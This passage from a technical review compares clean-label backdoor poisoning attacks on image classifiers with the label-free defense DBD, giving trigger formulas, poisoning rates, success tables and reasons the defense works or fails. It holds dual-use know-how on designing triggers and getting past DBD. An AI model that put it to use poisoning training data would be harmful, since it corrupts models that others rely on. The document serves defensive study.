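Attackers can also leave the bird as it is and change the trigger. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added a faint wave to the whole image, an attack that later papers call SIG. In an image $m$ columns wide, every pixel in column $j$ changes by

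$$v(j) = \Delta \sin(2\pi j f / m)$$

The attack on traffic signs used $\Delta = 20$ and $f = 6$, which produces six faint vertical bands that change pixel values by at most 20 out of 255. The attack on handwritten digits used a gradual brightening from left to right, which is hard to see but easy for a network to detect on a plain dark background. The same pattern didn't work on traffic signs, whose images have much more texture.

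Barni and colleagues aim for a poisoning rate at which the trigger is enough to make the model predict the target class, but the model can also predict that class without it.

SIG requires no knowledge of the victim's model, but it needs many poisons. When the target was the digit 4, poisoning 20% of the class gave an ASR of 23%, and poisoning 30% gave 67%. Success fell rapidly when less than 20% of the class was poisoned. For traffic signs, poisoning 20% of the class gave an ASR of 26% to 73% across four target signs with the weakest test-time trigger, and 78% to 93% with the strongest. These figures overstate the attack's success across all classes, because they average only the seven classes on which it worked best.

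The wave has nothing to do with the target class. Zeng and colleagues argue that arbitrary triggers of this kind are the reason why earlier attacks needed so many poisons. Their attack, Narcissus, computes a trigger that makes birds look even more like birds to a classifier:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{x \in D_t} \mathcal{L}\big(f_s(x + \delta),\, t\big)$$

$D_t$ is a set of images from the target class $t$, and $f_s$ is a substitute classifier that the attacker trains. The label-consistent attack alters each bird to raise a classifier's loss and then adds an unrelated trigger. Narcissus searches for a single pattern that lowers the loss on all the birds at once and uses it as the trigger.

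The attacker needs images of the target class and other images of the same general kind, but none from the victim's other classes. For CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues trained the substitute model on Tiny-ImageNet, excluding any classes that overlapped with CIFAR-10, and then briefly on images of birds, the target class. They changed each pixel value in the training images by at most 16 out of 255, and tripled the trigger's strength at test time.

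With 25 poisoned bird images, Narcissus reached an ASR of 97.36%, compared with 3.21% for the label-consistent attack and 2.60% for a plain corner trigger. It reached 99.89% with three poisoned photographs on a set of celebrity faces, and 85.81% with 50 on Tiny-ImageNet. The substitute's architecture mattered little, as the ASR was at least 82% across nine combinations of substitute and victim. The trigger contains a lot of fine detail, which makes it easy to detect. A smoother version reached 90.30%, but needed 400 poisons.

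In 2026, Yang and colleagues measured a much lower ASR for Narcissus, 0.53% with 20 poisons and a limit of 10 out of 255, and 0.97% when they made the trigger one and a half times as strong at test time. They used harsher conditions and a different target class. But Zeng and colleagues had reached about 30% with a limit of only 2 out of 255, so a fainter trigger alone doesn't seem to explain the gap.

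#### A trigger designed without data

Yang and colleagues' own trigger, the chequered pattern, comes from a calculation that uses no images or model at all. They wanted a pattern that differs as much as possible from the normal variation between photographs. For a pattern $\delta$ this means maximising $\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$, where the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how pixel values vary together in natural images. The attacker has no data from which to estimate $\Sigma$, so they assumed only that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. If all three colours change equally, the problem becomes

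$$\max_{g} \; \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} (g_i - g_j)^2 + \beta \sum_i g_i^2, \qquad -1 \le g_i \le 1$$

where $g_i$ is the change at pixel $i$, the first sum covers all pairs of horizontal and vertical neighbours, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. No squared difference can exceed 4, and it reaches 4 only if one neighbour is 1 and the other is −1. A chequered pattern achieves this for every pair at once, so it is the best solution, along with its inverse.

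The calculation shows which pattern stands out most under these assumptions, but not which one a network will learn. On CIFAR-10 with 20 poisons, the chequered pattern reached an ASR of 95.72%, random black and white dots 4.15%, and a chequered pattern with squares two pixels wide 33.93%. Vertical stripes reached 84.01% and horizontal stripes 58.44%, although the theory rates them equally, so something about how networks learn must also matter. A single poisoned image was still enough for an ASR of 74.41%.

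Transformers, a newer type of network, were harder to attack. One of them, ViT-Small, had an ASR of 35.77% with 20 poisons. It also had lower clean accuracy than the other networks, and Yang and colleagues suggest that transformers need more data to learn either the classes or the trigger.

BAAT, which uses an image-editing model to change a recognisable attribute of each photograph, was the closest competitor on CIFAR-10 in their comparison. It reached 34.99% there and 93.40% on IN-100. It beat the chequered pattern on IN-100, but its edits are much easier to see.

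### Choosing which images to poison

Most of these attacks pick their images at random, although some images are much harder to recognise than others. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues, 2024) adds an existing trigger to the hardest images and changes nothing else about them. Like the label-consistent attack, this encourages the model to learn the trigger, but the attacker finds difficult images instead of making them.

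Earlier selection methods trained a model on the whole labelled training set to find the hard images. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the attacker has only the target class, as when each supplier contributes one class to a shared dataset. They pass these images through a publicly available encoder and give each one a score:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x, x_i)$$

The $x_i$ are the $k$ images of the same class with the most similar feature vectors, and $d$ is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Nguyen and colleagues used $k = 50$. A high score means that even the image's nearest neighbours are far away, and the attacker poisons the images with the highest scores.

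The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) with 5% of the target class poisoned, which is 250 images on CIFAR-10. The encoder was trained with VICReg, a self-supervised method, and the victim was a ResNet-18. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign images.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, random images | CIFAR-10, selected images | GTSRB, random images | GTSRB, selected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 30.81% | 86.24% | 5.72% | 10.37% |
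| Blended | 28.94% | 44.64% | 36.35% | 39.36% |
| SIG | 50.28% | 76.35% | 47.63% | 54.85% |

With BadNets on CIFAR-10, 1,000 random images gave an ASR of 78.28%, less than 250 selected ones. An encoder trained with ImageNet labels did slightly better still, at 90.01%. With SIG, 1,000 random images gave an ASR of 78.45%, slightly more than 250 selected ones.

The gains on traffic signs were much smaller. Nguyen and colleagues point out that street signs differ greatly from the encoder's training images, and that the classes vary in size. The gains may also be smaller because all signs of one type look much the same, so a class contains few unusual images to choose from.

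The attack success rate with random images also varies between papers. In Turner and colleagues' tests, adding a plain trigger to 25% of the class gave a success rate above 50% for only one target class. Nguyen and colleagues got 78.28% with 20% of the class, but they tested a single target class and used a different network. The benefit of selection is therefore clearest when selected and random images are compared within the same paper.

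Selection can also be combined with other methods. Sleeper Agent poisons the target-class images with the largest gradients, and Souri and colleagues found that this noticeably improved the attack.

### Physical objects, laser scans and generated images

In all the backdoor attacks described so far, the attacker adds the trigger to a digital image at test time. If the model takes its images directly from a camera, the attacker needs a trigger that works as a physical object. Zeng and colleagues adapted Narcissus to produce one by restricting the trigger to a small square and optimising it under random changes of position, rotation and colour. They poisoned 50 photographs of bullfrogs with it and describe the result as the first workable clean-label backdoor in the physical world. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) studies physical triggers more broadly,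 in both face recognition and animal classification. Earlier work on physical triggers had mostly relied on false labels.

More recent work extends clean-label poisoning to other kinds of data. *Mirage* (2026) attacks systems that detect objects in LiDAR scans, the three-dimensional laser measurements used by many self-driving cars. The attacker changes the scanned scene but not the annotations, to make the detector assign an object to a chosen wrong class. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* targets training sets that mix photographs with generated images. It adds the trigger to an image's latent representation, the compressed form used by the image generator Stable Diffusion, rather than directly to the pixels.

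### What each attack changes and requires

The table compares the attacks on still images. All of them also require the attacker to get altered images of the target class into the training set.

| Attack | Described by | Is the trigger visible in training? | Is the natural content weakened? | What the attacker must know or have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | Turner and colleagues | Yes, but it can be faint | Yes, before the trigger is added | Images from several classes, to train a classifier or GAN |
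| Poison Frogs | Shafahi and colleagues | There is no trigger, though a faint copy of the attacked image may be visible | Yes, in the encoder's features | The victim's encoder and the test image to attack |
| Hidden Trigger | Saha and colleagues | No | Yes, in the encoder's features | The victim's encoder, which must stay mostly frozen, and images from the class to be misclassified |
| Sleeper Agent | Souri and colleagues | No | Not directly; the changes imitate the training effect of mislabelled images | Training data for a substitute network, but not the victim's model |
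| SIG | Barni and colleagues | Faintly, over the whole image | No | Only target-class images |
| Narcissus | Zeng and colleagues | Faintly, over the whole image | No, the trigger reinforces it | Target-class images and other images of the same general kind |
| Checkerboard | Yang and colleagues | Faintly, over the whole image | No | Only target-class images |
| Hard-sample selection | Nguyen and colleagues | Depends on the trigger used | No, the attacker picks images that are already unusual | Target-class images and a public encoder, or unrelated images to train a substitute |

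## Why might a correctly labelled poison survive the removal of labels?

DBD works on dirty-label poisons because their labels don't match the pictures. A photograph of a truck labelled "bird" has a high loss, so DBD removes its label, and the model then predicts "truck". A photograph of a bird with a trigger and the label "bird" has no such mismatch, so it could survive DBD, though this is an inference from how the defense works. The experiments cited below each support one step of the inference, mostly in settings that differ from DBD.

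### Two views of a bird with a trigger

In stage 1, SimCLR trains the encoder to give two altered copies of one photograph similar feature vectors. If the trigger survives the alterations, both copies of the poison contain a bird and a trigger. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, show how this could tie the two together. They assume that the feature vector of a triggered image is a weighted mix of one vector for the content $x$ and one for the trigger $r$:

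$$f(x \oplus r) = (1-\alpha) f(x) + \alpha f(r)$$

If a plus sign marks the second copy, the similarity between the two copies is

$$(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^\top f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)^\top f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\left[f(x)^\top f(r^+) + f(r)^\top f(x^+)\right]$$

The two products in square brackets compare the bird with the trigger. At $\alpha = 0.2$, each has a weight of 0.16, compared with 0.64 for the bird's similarity to itself and 0.04 for the trigger's. Training raises the whole sum, so it also makes the trigger's features more like the bird's, without using a label. Adding the trigger to a truck would then move the truck's features towards those of birds.

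A dirty-label attacker puts the same trigger on images of trucks, frogs, ships and other classes. By the same formula, the encoder would tie the trigger weakly to each of these classes, and without labels nothing would link it to "bird" in particular. Discarding labels in stage 1 should therefore hurt the dirty-label attacker more. Li and colleagues put their trigger only on images of the target class, and their attack succeeded against several self-supervised methods.

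The derivation assumes that features mix in this way, which is only approximately true, and only in some encoders. It also leaves out the part of SimCLR's loss that pushes different photographs apart. If 2.5% of the training set is poisoned, a batch of 512 photographs contains about 13 bird photographs with the trigger. The trigger helps the encoder tell each of these from the 499 photographs without it, but not from the other 12, which limits how much the encoder can reduce its loss by representing the trigger.

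The trigger can also be too strong. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound on the expected similarity between a triggered image from another class and an ordinary image of the target class:

$$\alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If it is 0.1, the bound is 0.14 at $\alpha = 0.2$, rises to 0.55 near $\alpha = 0.78$ and is below zero at $\alpha = 0.95$. A faint trigger has little effect on the features, while a very strong one obscures the bird. The measurements rose and fell in the same way, although a falling lower bound doesn't prove that the similarity falls.

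An overly strong trigger may be less of a problem for an attack on DBD. Li and colleagues' attack relies on triggered images ending up among ordinary images of the target class. If a strong trigger put the poisoned bird images in a separate cluster, DBD's final layer would still train on that cluster, where every image would be labelled "bird".

### When the labels return

In stage 2, the final layer trains on the frozen features with all the original labels. In both kinds of attack, every triggered image in the training set is labelled "bird", so there is no triggered truck labelled "truck" as a counterexample. The mislabelled truck has features like those of thousands of correctly labelled trucks, but its label conflicts with theirs. DBD uses symmetric cross-entropy, a loss designed for wrong labels, to limit the influence of such conflicts. The bird's label matches those of images with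 similar features, so it creates no such conflict.

The same difference affects the split. Suppose the model gives "bird" a probability of 0.98 for the triggered bird and 0.02 for the truck. With DBD's weights and the constant $C = 10$ used earlier, the bird's loss is about 0.2 and the truck's is about 10. The bird would probably join the trusted pool and keep its label. Stage 3 would then train the whole network, including the encoder, on this image and its label, much as ordinary training would.

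### Deleting a label the model can guess

The split may still put the triggered bird in the half that loses its labels. MixMatch then uses the current model to predict a pseudo-label, and a good model predicts "bird", so DBD replaces the attacker's label with an identical one. The truck's pseudo-label is "truck", so further training weakens the link between the trigger and "bird".

Research on semi-supervised learning supports this step. Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, found that existing backdoor attacks failed when applied to unlabelled data. They concluded that the attacker should poison images of the target class, because the model will eventually label these correctly on its own. As training on these images continues, the model can learn the trigger instead of the more complex features of the bird. Their own attack covers the whole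 image with a repetitive grid, so that the trigger survives the removal of random patches and other strong alterations. With 0.2% of the training data poisoned, its ASR exceeded 80% for most combinations of four datasets and five algorithms, including MixMatch.

Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, compared poisons with and without labels. They added a trigger to all four corners of 500 target-class images from CIFAR-10 and left the images otherwise unchanged. In ordinary training with labels, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 32.9%. They then trained with FixMatch, a method related to MixMatch that uses a pseudo-label only when the model is confident enough. With 250 labelled images and the poisons unlabelled, the average ASR rose to 73.7%.

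Removing the labels made this attack stronger, possibly because a model with only 250 labels takes a long time to learn what each class looks like, which makes an easy trigger more useful. DBD begins stage 3 with a trained encoder and 25,000 labels, so the effect may be smaller there. The results also varied widely between target classes. With very slight changes to the images, the attack was weak for aeroplanes, cars and ships. Connor and Emanuele suggest that cars and ships may have more distinctive features, which the model can use instead of the trigger.

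With labels, the ASR rose gradually, but with FixMatch it stayed low for many steps and then jumped. At the jump, the model gave nearly all the poisons the target class as their pseudo-label, including some it had confidently assigned to other classes. The trigger can therefore determine the pseudo-label once the model has begun to use it. DBD sorts its images again after every pass, so the same process could return labels to poisons that had lost them.

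### Three conditions

For a clean-label poison to get through all three stages, three conditions must hold at once:

- The encoder represents the trigger, so adding the trigger changes the feature vector.
- The classifier gains by using the trigger, because the trigger lowers the loss by more than the natural content already does.
- The poison keeps its natural features, so DBD either trusts its label or guesses the same one.

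If the encoder does not represent the trigger, it encodes the poison like any other photograph of a bird. If the trigger does not help the classifier predict the label, the classifier gives it little weight even when the encoder represents it. If the poison has lost its natural features, DBD can treat it like a photograph of a truck mislabelled as a bird.

### How much the classifier gains

Images that the model finds hard to classify have more influence on training, which is why Turner and colleagues weaken the birds. A small logistic classifier shows how large this effect can be. Let the probability of "bird" be

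$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z + wr)}}$$

where $z$ is the logit from the natural content, $r$ is 1 if the image has the trigger and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is the weight on the trigger, which starts at 0. For an image labelled "bird", the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $w$ is $-(1-p)\,r$. Each update therefore raises the weight in proportion to the error, $1-p$.

If the content of a bird photograph already gives a logit of 4 for "bird", the error is about 0.018 and the trigger receives little gradient. If the attacker has weakened the content until its logit is 0, the error is 0.5, about 28 times as large. For a truck labelled "bird" with a logit of −4, the error is 0.982, about 55 times as large as in the first case.

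The table continues the calculation for 600 updates on one poisoned image at a learning rate of 0.1, with the content's logit held fixed. The last column gives the probability of "bird" that the classifier then assigns to a new truck image with the trigger, when the image's content has a logit of −4. Without the trigger, that probability is 2%.

| Poisoned training image | Logit from content | Error at the start | Final weight on the trigger | Probability of "bird" for a triggered truck |
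|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bird | 4 | 0.018 | 0.7 | 4% |
| Weakened bird | 0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 51% |
| Truck labelled "bird" | −4 | 0.982 | 8.0 | 98% |

In each row, the content and the trigger together produce a logit between 4 and 5. The trigger contributes roughly the part of the logit that the content doesn't, which is very little when the image clearly shows a bird.

The encoder also affects the gain. If it represents the trigger three times as strongly, so that $r = 3$, the weight at first grows three times as fast and each unit of weight adds three times as much to the logit, so the trigger's contribution grows nine times as fast. This may be why an attack with a very easily learned trigger, such as the chequered pattern, can succeed without weakening the birds.

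These figures are for plain cross-entropy. DBD's symmetric cross-entropy gives the most influence to images the model is uncertain about, in this case the weakened bird. With $C = 10$, the initial gradient on the trigger weight is about 2.55 in size for that bird, 0.18 for the clear bird and 0.27 for the truck. This result follows from the formula, and Huang and colleagues don't report testing it. The effect matters only if the encoder represents the trigger and its features leave the weakened bird's class ambiguous.

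### Stronger poisons look less like their class

The attacker therefore faces a trade-off, because weakening the bird's natural features makes the trigger more useful to the classifier but also moves the image away from other birds in the encoder's feature space. Huang and colleagues partly attribute DBD's success against the label-consistent attack to the fact that an adversarially altered bird can resemble another class to a network, even though it still looks like a bird to a person.

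In the logistic example, the weakened bird has a loss of about 5 under DBD's formula, compared with 0.2 for the clear bird. It could therefore easily fall outside the trusted pool and lose its label. The model might then give it the pseudo-label "frog" or "aeroplane", and training on that label would work against the attacker.

Connor and Emanuele observed this trade-off when they applied adversarial perturbations of increasing size before adding the trigger. When the perturbation could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255, the average ASR was 93.6% with FixMatch and 82.58% in ordinary training. With much larger perturbations, the ASR kept rising in ordinary training, but the attack failed with FixMatch. At a limit of 32 out of 255, the model confidently assigned most of the poisons to classes other than the target. These pseudo-labels were spread over many classes, so the trigger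 no longer predicted any one of them, and they conclude that the network learned to ignore it. This doesn't happen in ordinary training because the poisons keep the target label.

Weakening the content by blending images can also go too far. Connor and Emanuele mixed each target-class image with an image from another class. The attack worked well for all the target classes when the other image made up 40% of the blend, but failed when it made up 60%.

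The trade-off also applies to unaltered images. Nguyen and colleagues choose photographs that lie far from the rest of their class in the features of a self-supervised encoder. For CIFAR-10 aeroplanes, this distance correlated at 0.504 with a standard measure of how hard an image is for a classifier to learn. The photographs that most help the attacker in ordinary training therefore tend to be those that a label-free encoder places away from their class. A correlation of this size leaves many exceptions, including some hard-to-learn images that lie close to their class.

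#### Ways around the trade-off

An attacker can perturb some poisons more strongly than others. Connor and Emanuele propose using most of the poisons to establish a weak link between the trigger and the target class, and a few confusing ones to strengthen it. In their test with 500 poisoned photographs of cars, replacing 25 unaltered photographs with strongly perturbed ones made the attack more successful, but the attack failed when all 500 were strongly perturbed.

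The attack can be sensitive to the number of strongly perturbed photographs. When the other photographs were already moderately perturbed, 25 strongly perturbed ones helped slightly, but 125 made the attack fail. The attacker would have to choose this number without seeing the defender's model, and the best number could differ between DBD and FixMatch.

SIG, Narcissus and Checkerboard instead leave the bird intact and improve the trigger. These poisons should stay close to their class, so their success would depend mainly on whether the label-free encoder represents the trigger. Narcissus and Checkerboard rely on fine detail, so SimCLR's blurring may remove much of their triggers. SIG's smooth wave would probably survive better.

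This protection may not last through stage 3, which retrains the encoder with labels for the trusted images. The encoder could then learn a trigger it ignored in stage 1, if the trigger survives MixMatch's own alterations and still helps to predict the label. DBD would already have trained the model to recognise ordinary birds by then, so the trigger would help less.

### Feature collision depends on one encoder

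In feature collision, the attacker alters a bird image so that its features match a truck's on one particular encoder. DBD trains a new encoder after the attacker has made the poisons, and the new encoder may place the altered bird among ordinary birds again.

A single poison failed when Shafahi and colleagues retrained the whole network. According to them, the poison exploits flaws in the early layers, and training on it with its correct label repairs those flaws. Ten passes at a very low learning rate were enough.

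DBD has no labels in stage 1 to help repair such flaws. But its new encoder starts from random weights, so it may not develop the same flaws. Some adversarial changes carry over from one network to another, so part of the match could survive. The faint copies of the target image that Shafahi and colleagues blended into their later poisons should survive better, because they add real features of that image to the pixels.

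*Bullseye Polytope* (2020) reports that retraining the encoder makes the result of such attacks unpredictable even when the attacker knows the whole model. It addresses this by matching the features at several layers at once, which increases the computation needed to make the poisons. Even with a fixed encoder, placing poisons close to the target image in feature space may not be enough. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* shows a two-dimensional example where two poisons are the closest training points to the target, yet a linear classifier still classifies the target correctly. Its attack places the poisons so that the target lies on or near the line between them, or inside the region they enclose if there are more than two.

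Huang and colleagues had a similar result with their optimised full-image trigger, which they computed on a trained encoder. Its ASR was 99.70% without a defense and 1.02% with DBD. They think the trigger lost its effect because DBD trained a new encoder from different random weights. Their experiment used dirty-label poisons, so it doesn't test feature collision itself, but it does show that designing a trigger for an unknown encoder is difficult.

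The hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues has a further problem. Its training images never contain the trigger, so a new encoder cannot learn that the trigger and the bird occur together. If the features no longer match, the poisoned images are little more than slightly altered pictures of birds.

Even if the match survived, it might not help the attacker. The bird would lie among trucks in feature space but keep the label "bird", much the same contradiction as in a dirty-label poison. DBD would probably give the image a high loss, remove its label and predict "truck". Feature collision was designed for a victim who trains a final layer on every label and then stops, and DBD's later stages could undo what that layer had learned.

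Stage 2 by itself resembles the setting where feature collision works best, because it trains only a final layer on frozen features. If a defender saved time by downloading a public encoder instead of training a new one, the attacker could compute poisons for that encoder in advance. The defender would then depend much more on the split and on retraining the whole network afterwards.

Sleeper Agent doesn't have to match a fixed encoder, but it does have to match gradients, which Souri and colleagues compute with the label "bird". In stage 1, DBD doesn't use that label and minimises a different loss, so the match may not hold. It could hold again in stage 3 for any poisons in the trusted pool, but by then the network's weights would be very different from those of the attacker's substitute.

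## Does label-free training stop the standard label-consistent attack?

Label-free training stops the standard label-consistent attack in most published tests. When Huang and colleagues used the attack on CIFAR-10, DBD reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from over 99% to almost zero. Four other papers have since tested the same combination. DBD also stopped the attack in three of them, but in the fourth it barely weakened one version.

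Huang and colleagues used the adversarial-perturbation version of the attack, changing each pixel value in cat photographs by at most 16 or 32 out of 255. They then added the two-by-two-pixel square from their BadNets test and kept the label "cat". They poisoned either 1,250 cat photographs, a quarter of the class, or 300, a number that Turner and colleagues had used.

| Largest change per pixel value | Poisons | ASR, no defense | ASR, DBD | Clean accuracy, no defense | Clean accuracy, DBD |
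|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 300 | 92.20% | 0.46% | 95.34% | 91.88% |
| 16 | 1,250 | 99.33% | 0.01% | 94.90% | 89.67% |
| 32 | 300 | 97.69% | 0.15% | 94.94% | 90.04% |
| 32 | 1,250 | 99.19% | 0.34% | 94.82% | 91.45% |

An ASR of 0.01% means the model classified one of the 9,000 triggered test images as a cat. The defense also lowered clean accuracy by between 3.4 and 5.2 percentage points, somewhat more than in the dirty-label tests. A defender with some clean images could have avoided this loss by using Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs the likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it. Neural Cleanse reduced the ASR from 99.33% to 1.31% and left accuracy at 94.94%. But Huang and colleagues had to give it clean images equal to 5% of the training set, while DBD needs none.

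### Which stage stops the attack

Huang and colleagues also tested incomplete versions of DBD against the attack, with the larger perturbation and 1,250 poisons.

| Version | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 99.19% | 94.82% |
| DBD, but with an encoder trained with labels | 98.50% | 90.70% |
| Label-free encoder, final layer trained with plain cross-entropy | 5.87% | 82.08% |
| Label-free encoder, final layer trained with symmetric cross-entropy | 5.43% | 81.81% |
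| The same, with the final layer tuned further on the trusted pool only | 1.44% | 77.44% |
| Full DBD | 0.34% | 91.45% |

Most of the protection comes from training the encoder without labels. When the encoder was trained with labels, DBD's later stages lowered the ASR by less than one point. With a label-free encoder, the ASR was already 5.87% before DBD sorted any images by loss.

That 5.87% is the most informative figure in the table, because the final layer trained on all 1,250 poisons, labeled "cat", using a loss that does not protect against bad data. If the encoder's features had contained a clear trace of the square, the final layer could have linked it to "cat".

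Part of the 5.87% must be ordinary error, as in the dirty-label tests. If the model spread its mistakes evenly over the wrong classes, it would classify about 2% of non-cat images as cats even without a backdoor. The true share is probably higher, because networks often confuse dogs with cats. Huang and colleagues don't report how often this model predicts "cat" without the trigger, so a weak backdoor could account for the rest.

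Symmetric cross-entropy made almost no difference here, as one would expect of a loss designed for wrong labels when the labels are correct.

The choice of label-free training method also mattered little. In the full defense, the ASR was 0.19% with MoCo-V2 and 0.17% with BYOL, and clean accuracy was 91.46% and 90.09%. Unlike SimCLR and MoCo-V2, BYOL doesn't push the features of different images apart, so that can't be what stops the attack. All three train on heavily altered views of each image, and those alterations may matter more.

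### Why the poisons fail

In an appendix, Huang and colleagues explain why the defense works on poisons that all come from one class, in this case cats. The attacker alters each cat image to raise a classifier's loss, without choosing which wrong class it should resemble. One may look like a dog to a network and another like a frog, so a label-free encoder scatters the poisons rather than keeping them together.

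Their direct evidence is two t-SNE plots, which show feature vectors in two dimensions. The poisoned cats form a separate cluster in a network trained with labels, but not in one trained with SimCLR for 1,000 passes. The comparison is not quite even, because the first plot includes all the poisons and the second includes only 30% of them, so any cluster in the second would look thinner.

The paper also describes the second plot in two ways that are hard to reconcile. According to the caption, poisons lie close to images of their true class after self-supervised training. According to the appendix, they separate into different areas, as images from several classes would. Both descriptions can be right for dirty-label poisons. But a label-consistent poison's true class is "cat", so it would lie among the cats if the caption is right and somewhere else if the appendix is. A poison among the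 cats would have a low loss and a pseudo-label of "cat", so it could survive.

The later stages' results agree better with the appendix. In one count, only 13 of the 1,250 poisoned images entered the trusted pool, although the split may also have excluded many ordinary cat images.

The final ASR is also lower than ordinary mistakes would produce. The model with an ASR of 0.01% had a clean accuracy of 89.67%. If its mistakes were spread evenly across classes, it would classify about 100 of the 9,000 test images from other classes as cats, but it classified only one as a cat when the square was added. The network seems to have learned to treat the square as evidence against "cat". This would happen if MixMatch gave the poisons pseudo-labels such as "dog" and "frog", because the square would then appear mostly on images with those labels.

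A clean-label poison has to meet three conditions to survive DBD, and two of them seem to fail here, at different stages. In stage 2, the encoder doesn't represent the trigger clearly enough for the final layer to use it. Scattering can't explain this failure, because it would have helped the attacker at this stage. If the encoder placed the poisons among dogs and frogs but they had the label "cat", the final layer could not classify them by their content, and a readable trigger would be very useful for predicting that label.

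In stage 3 the encoder trains again, now with some labels, and could still learn the square. But the poisoned images have lost their natural features, so DBD treats their labels as unreliable and replaces them with guesses, which protects the model. The remaining condition, that using the trigger helps the classifier, probably held, since the attacker perturbs the images for that purpose.

### Repetitions by other groups

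Gao and colleagues repeated the test when they evaluated ASD. They used the same trigger and target class on CIFAR-10, again poisoned a quarter of the class, and limited pixel changes to 16 out of 255. They trained DBD's encoder for 1,000 passes instead of 100, but the ASR was still only 0.1%, so the longer training did not make the attack work.

They also tested the attack on three other datasets: German traffic signs (GTSRB), 30 classes from ImageNet, and 30 people from the face collection VGGFace2. Huang and colleagues had not reported results for this attack on any of them.

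Three papers that propose other defenses also compare against DBD. *Training with More Confidence* (2022) used poisoned images released by Turner and colleagues. *The Victim and The Beneficiary* started with perturbed images from Turner and colleagues and added the two-by-two square. In *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (2023), every method in the comparison that included DBD kept the ASR of the clean-label attack at or below 1.31%. The table gives the other two papers' results.

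| Tested by | Dataset | ASR, no defense | ASR, DBD | Clean accuracy, no defense | Clean accuracy, DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Gao and colleagues | GTSRB | 100% | 0.3% | 97.3% | 89.7% |
| Gao and colleagues | ImageNet, 30 classes | 42.8% | 0% | 80.1% | 81.8% |
| Gao and colleagues | VGGFace2, 30 classes | 98.9% | 0.3% | 91.8% | 90.4% |
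| *Training with More Confidence* | CIFAR-10 | 83.42% | 1.87% | 94.73% | 91.08% |
| *The Victim and The Beneficiary*, perturbation 16 | CIFAR-10 | 96.93% | 91.08% | 94.98% | 92.85% |
| *The Victim and The Beneficiary*, perturbation 32 | CIFAR-10 | 94.73% | 14.88% | 95.03% | 93.24% |

The ImageNet result is the least convincing success because the attack was weak even without a defense. On traffic signs, DBD stopped an attack that fully succeeded without a defense, but clean accuracy fell by 7.6 points.

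All of these papers present a competing defense, so their authors had little reason to make DBD look good. This makes their favourable results more convincing, but it is also a reason for some caution about the unfavourable one. An error in running DBD seems unlikely, though, because in the same tests *The Victim and The Beneficiary* found that DBD held BadNets to 3.06%, Blended to 3.78% and WaNet to 0.11%, roughly in line with the original results.

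### The test in which DBD failed

With the smaller perturbation, DBD reduced the ASR only from 96.93% to 91.08%. In Huang and colleagues' test, which used the same nominal limit and the same size of square, DBD had reduced the ASR to 0.01%. The two tests differed in several ways, but nobody has traced the cause of the difference in results.

*The Victim and The Beneficiary* used "aeroplane" as the target class, while the original test used "cat". Networks tend to recognise aeroplanes more easily than cats, so a perturbed aeroplane may retain more of its identifying features. DBD would then be more likely to keep its label, or to predict "aeroplane" after removing the label.

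The perturbed images also came from different sources. Turner and colleagues computed theirs on adversarially trained networks, which learn to resist such perturbations, and Huang and colleagues generated their own. A perturbation that fools one kind of network may have less effect on another, even at the same size. But *Training with More Confidence* also used released images, and DBD worked there, so the images' origin can't be the whole explanation.

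It isn't clear how many aeroplanes were poisoned. *The Victim and The Beneficiary* gives a poisoning rate of 10% for all its attacks. If that meant 10% of CIFAR-10, every aeroplane in the training set would be poisoned. A model trained on such data should fail on ordinary aeroplanes, as Turner and colleagues found when they poisoned a whole class. But the undefended model had a clean accuracy of 94.98%, so a rate of 10% of the class, or 500 images, would fit better.

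The best clue is the effect of the perturbation's size. The two versions of the attack were about equally strong without a defense, but under DBD the ASR was 91.08% with the smaller perturbation and 14.88% with the larger one. This fits the survival argument, because a less altered aeroplane keeps more of its natural features. Connor and Emanuele saw a similar effect with FixMatch. Confirming the explanation for DBD would require knowing which poisoned aeroplanes entered the trusted pool and what pseudo-labels the others received, and *The Victim and The Beneficiary* reports neither.

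These poisons were fairly easy to stop by other means. In the same test, anti-backdoor learning, which uses the labels of suspicious images to unlearn them, reduced the ASR to 0.54%. Its clean accuracy was 90.29%, about 2.5 points below DBD's.

### A trigger that cropping removes

A small square in one corner is among the easiest triggers for SimCLR to destroy. SimCLR usually makes each view by cropping the image to between 8% and 100% of its area and enlarging the crop. If the crops are square and every area in this range is equally likely, about 7% of crops of a CIFAR-10 image contain the whole corner square. Both views of an image contain it only about once in 200 times, so the encoder can rarely match two views by the trigger.

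Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 typically shifts the image by up to four pixels in each direction, which leaves the whole square in the picture about 31% of the time. That was evidently enough for the attack to work against undefended models in Huang and colleagues' tests, although Turner and colleagues had needed a copy of their pattern in every corner to withstand standard augmentation.

Later work often keeps the four-corner design. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2024), whose code builds on the benchmark BackdoorBench, runs the label-consistent attack with four 3×3 checkerboards. The original DBD test used a single square on CIFAR-10, as did Gao and colleagues when they repeated it.

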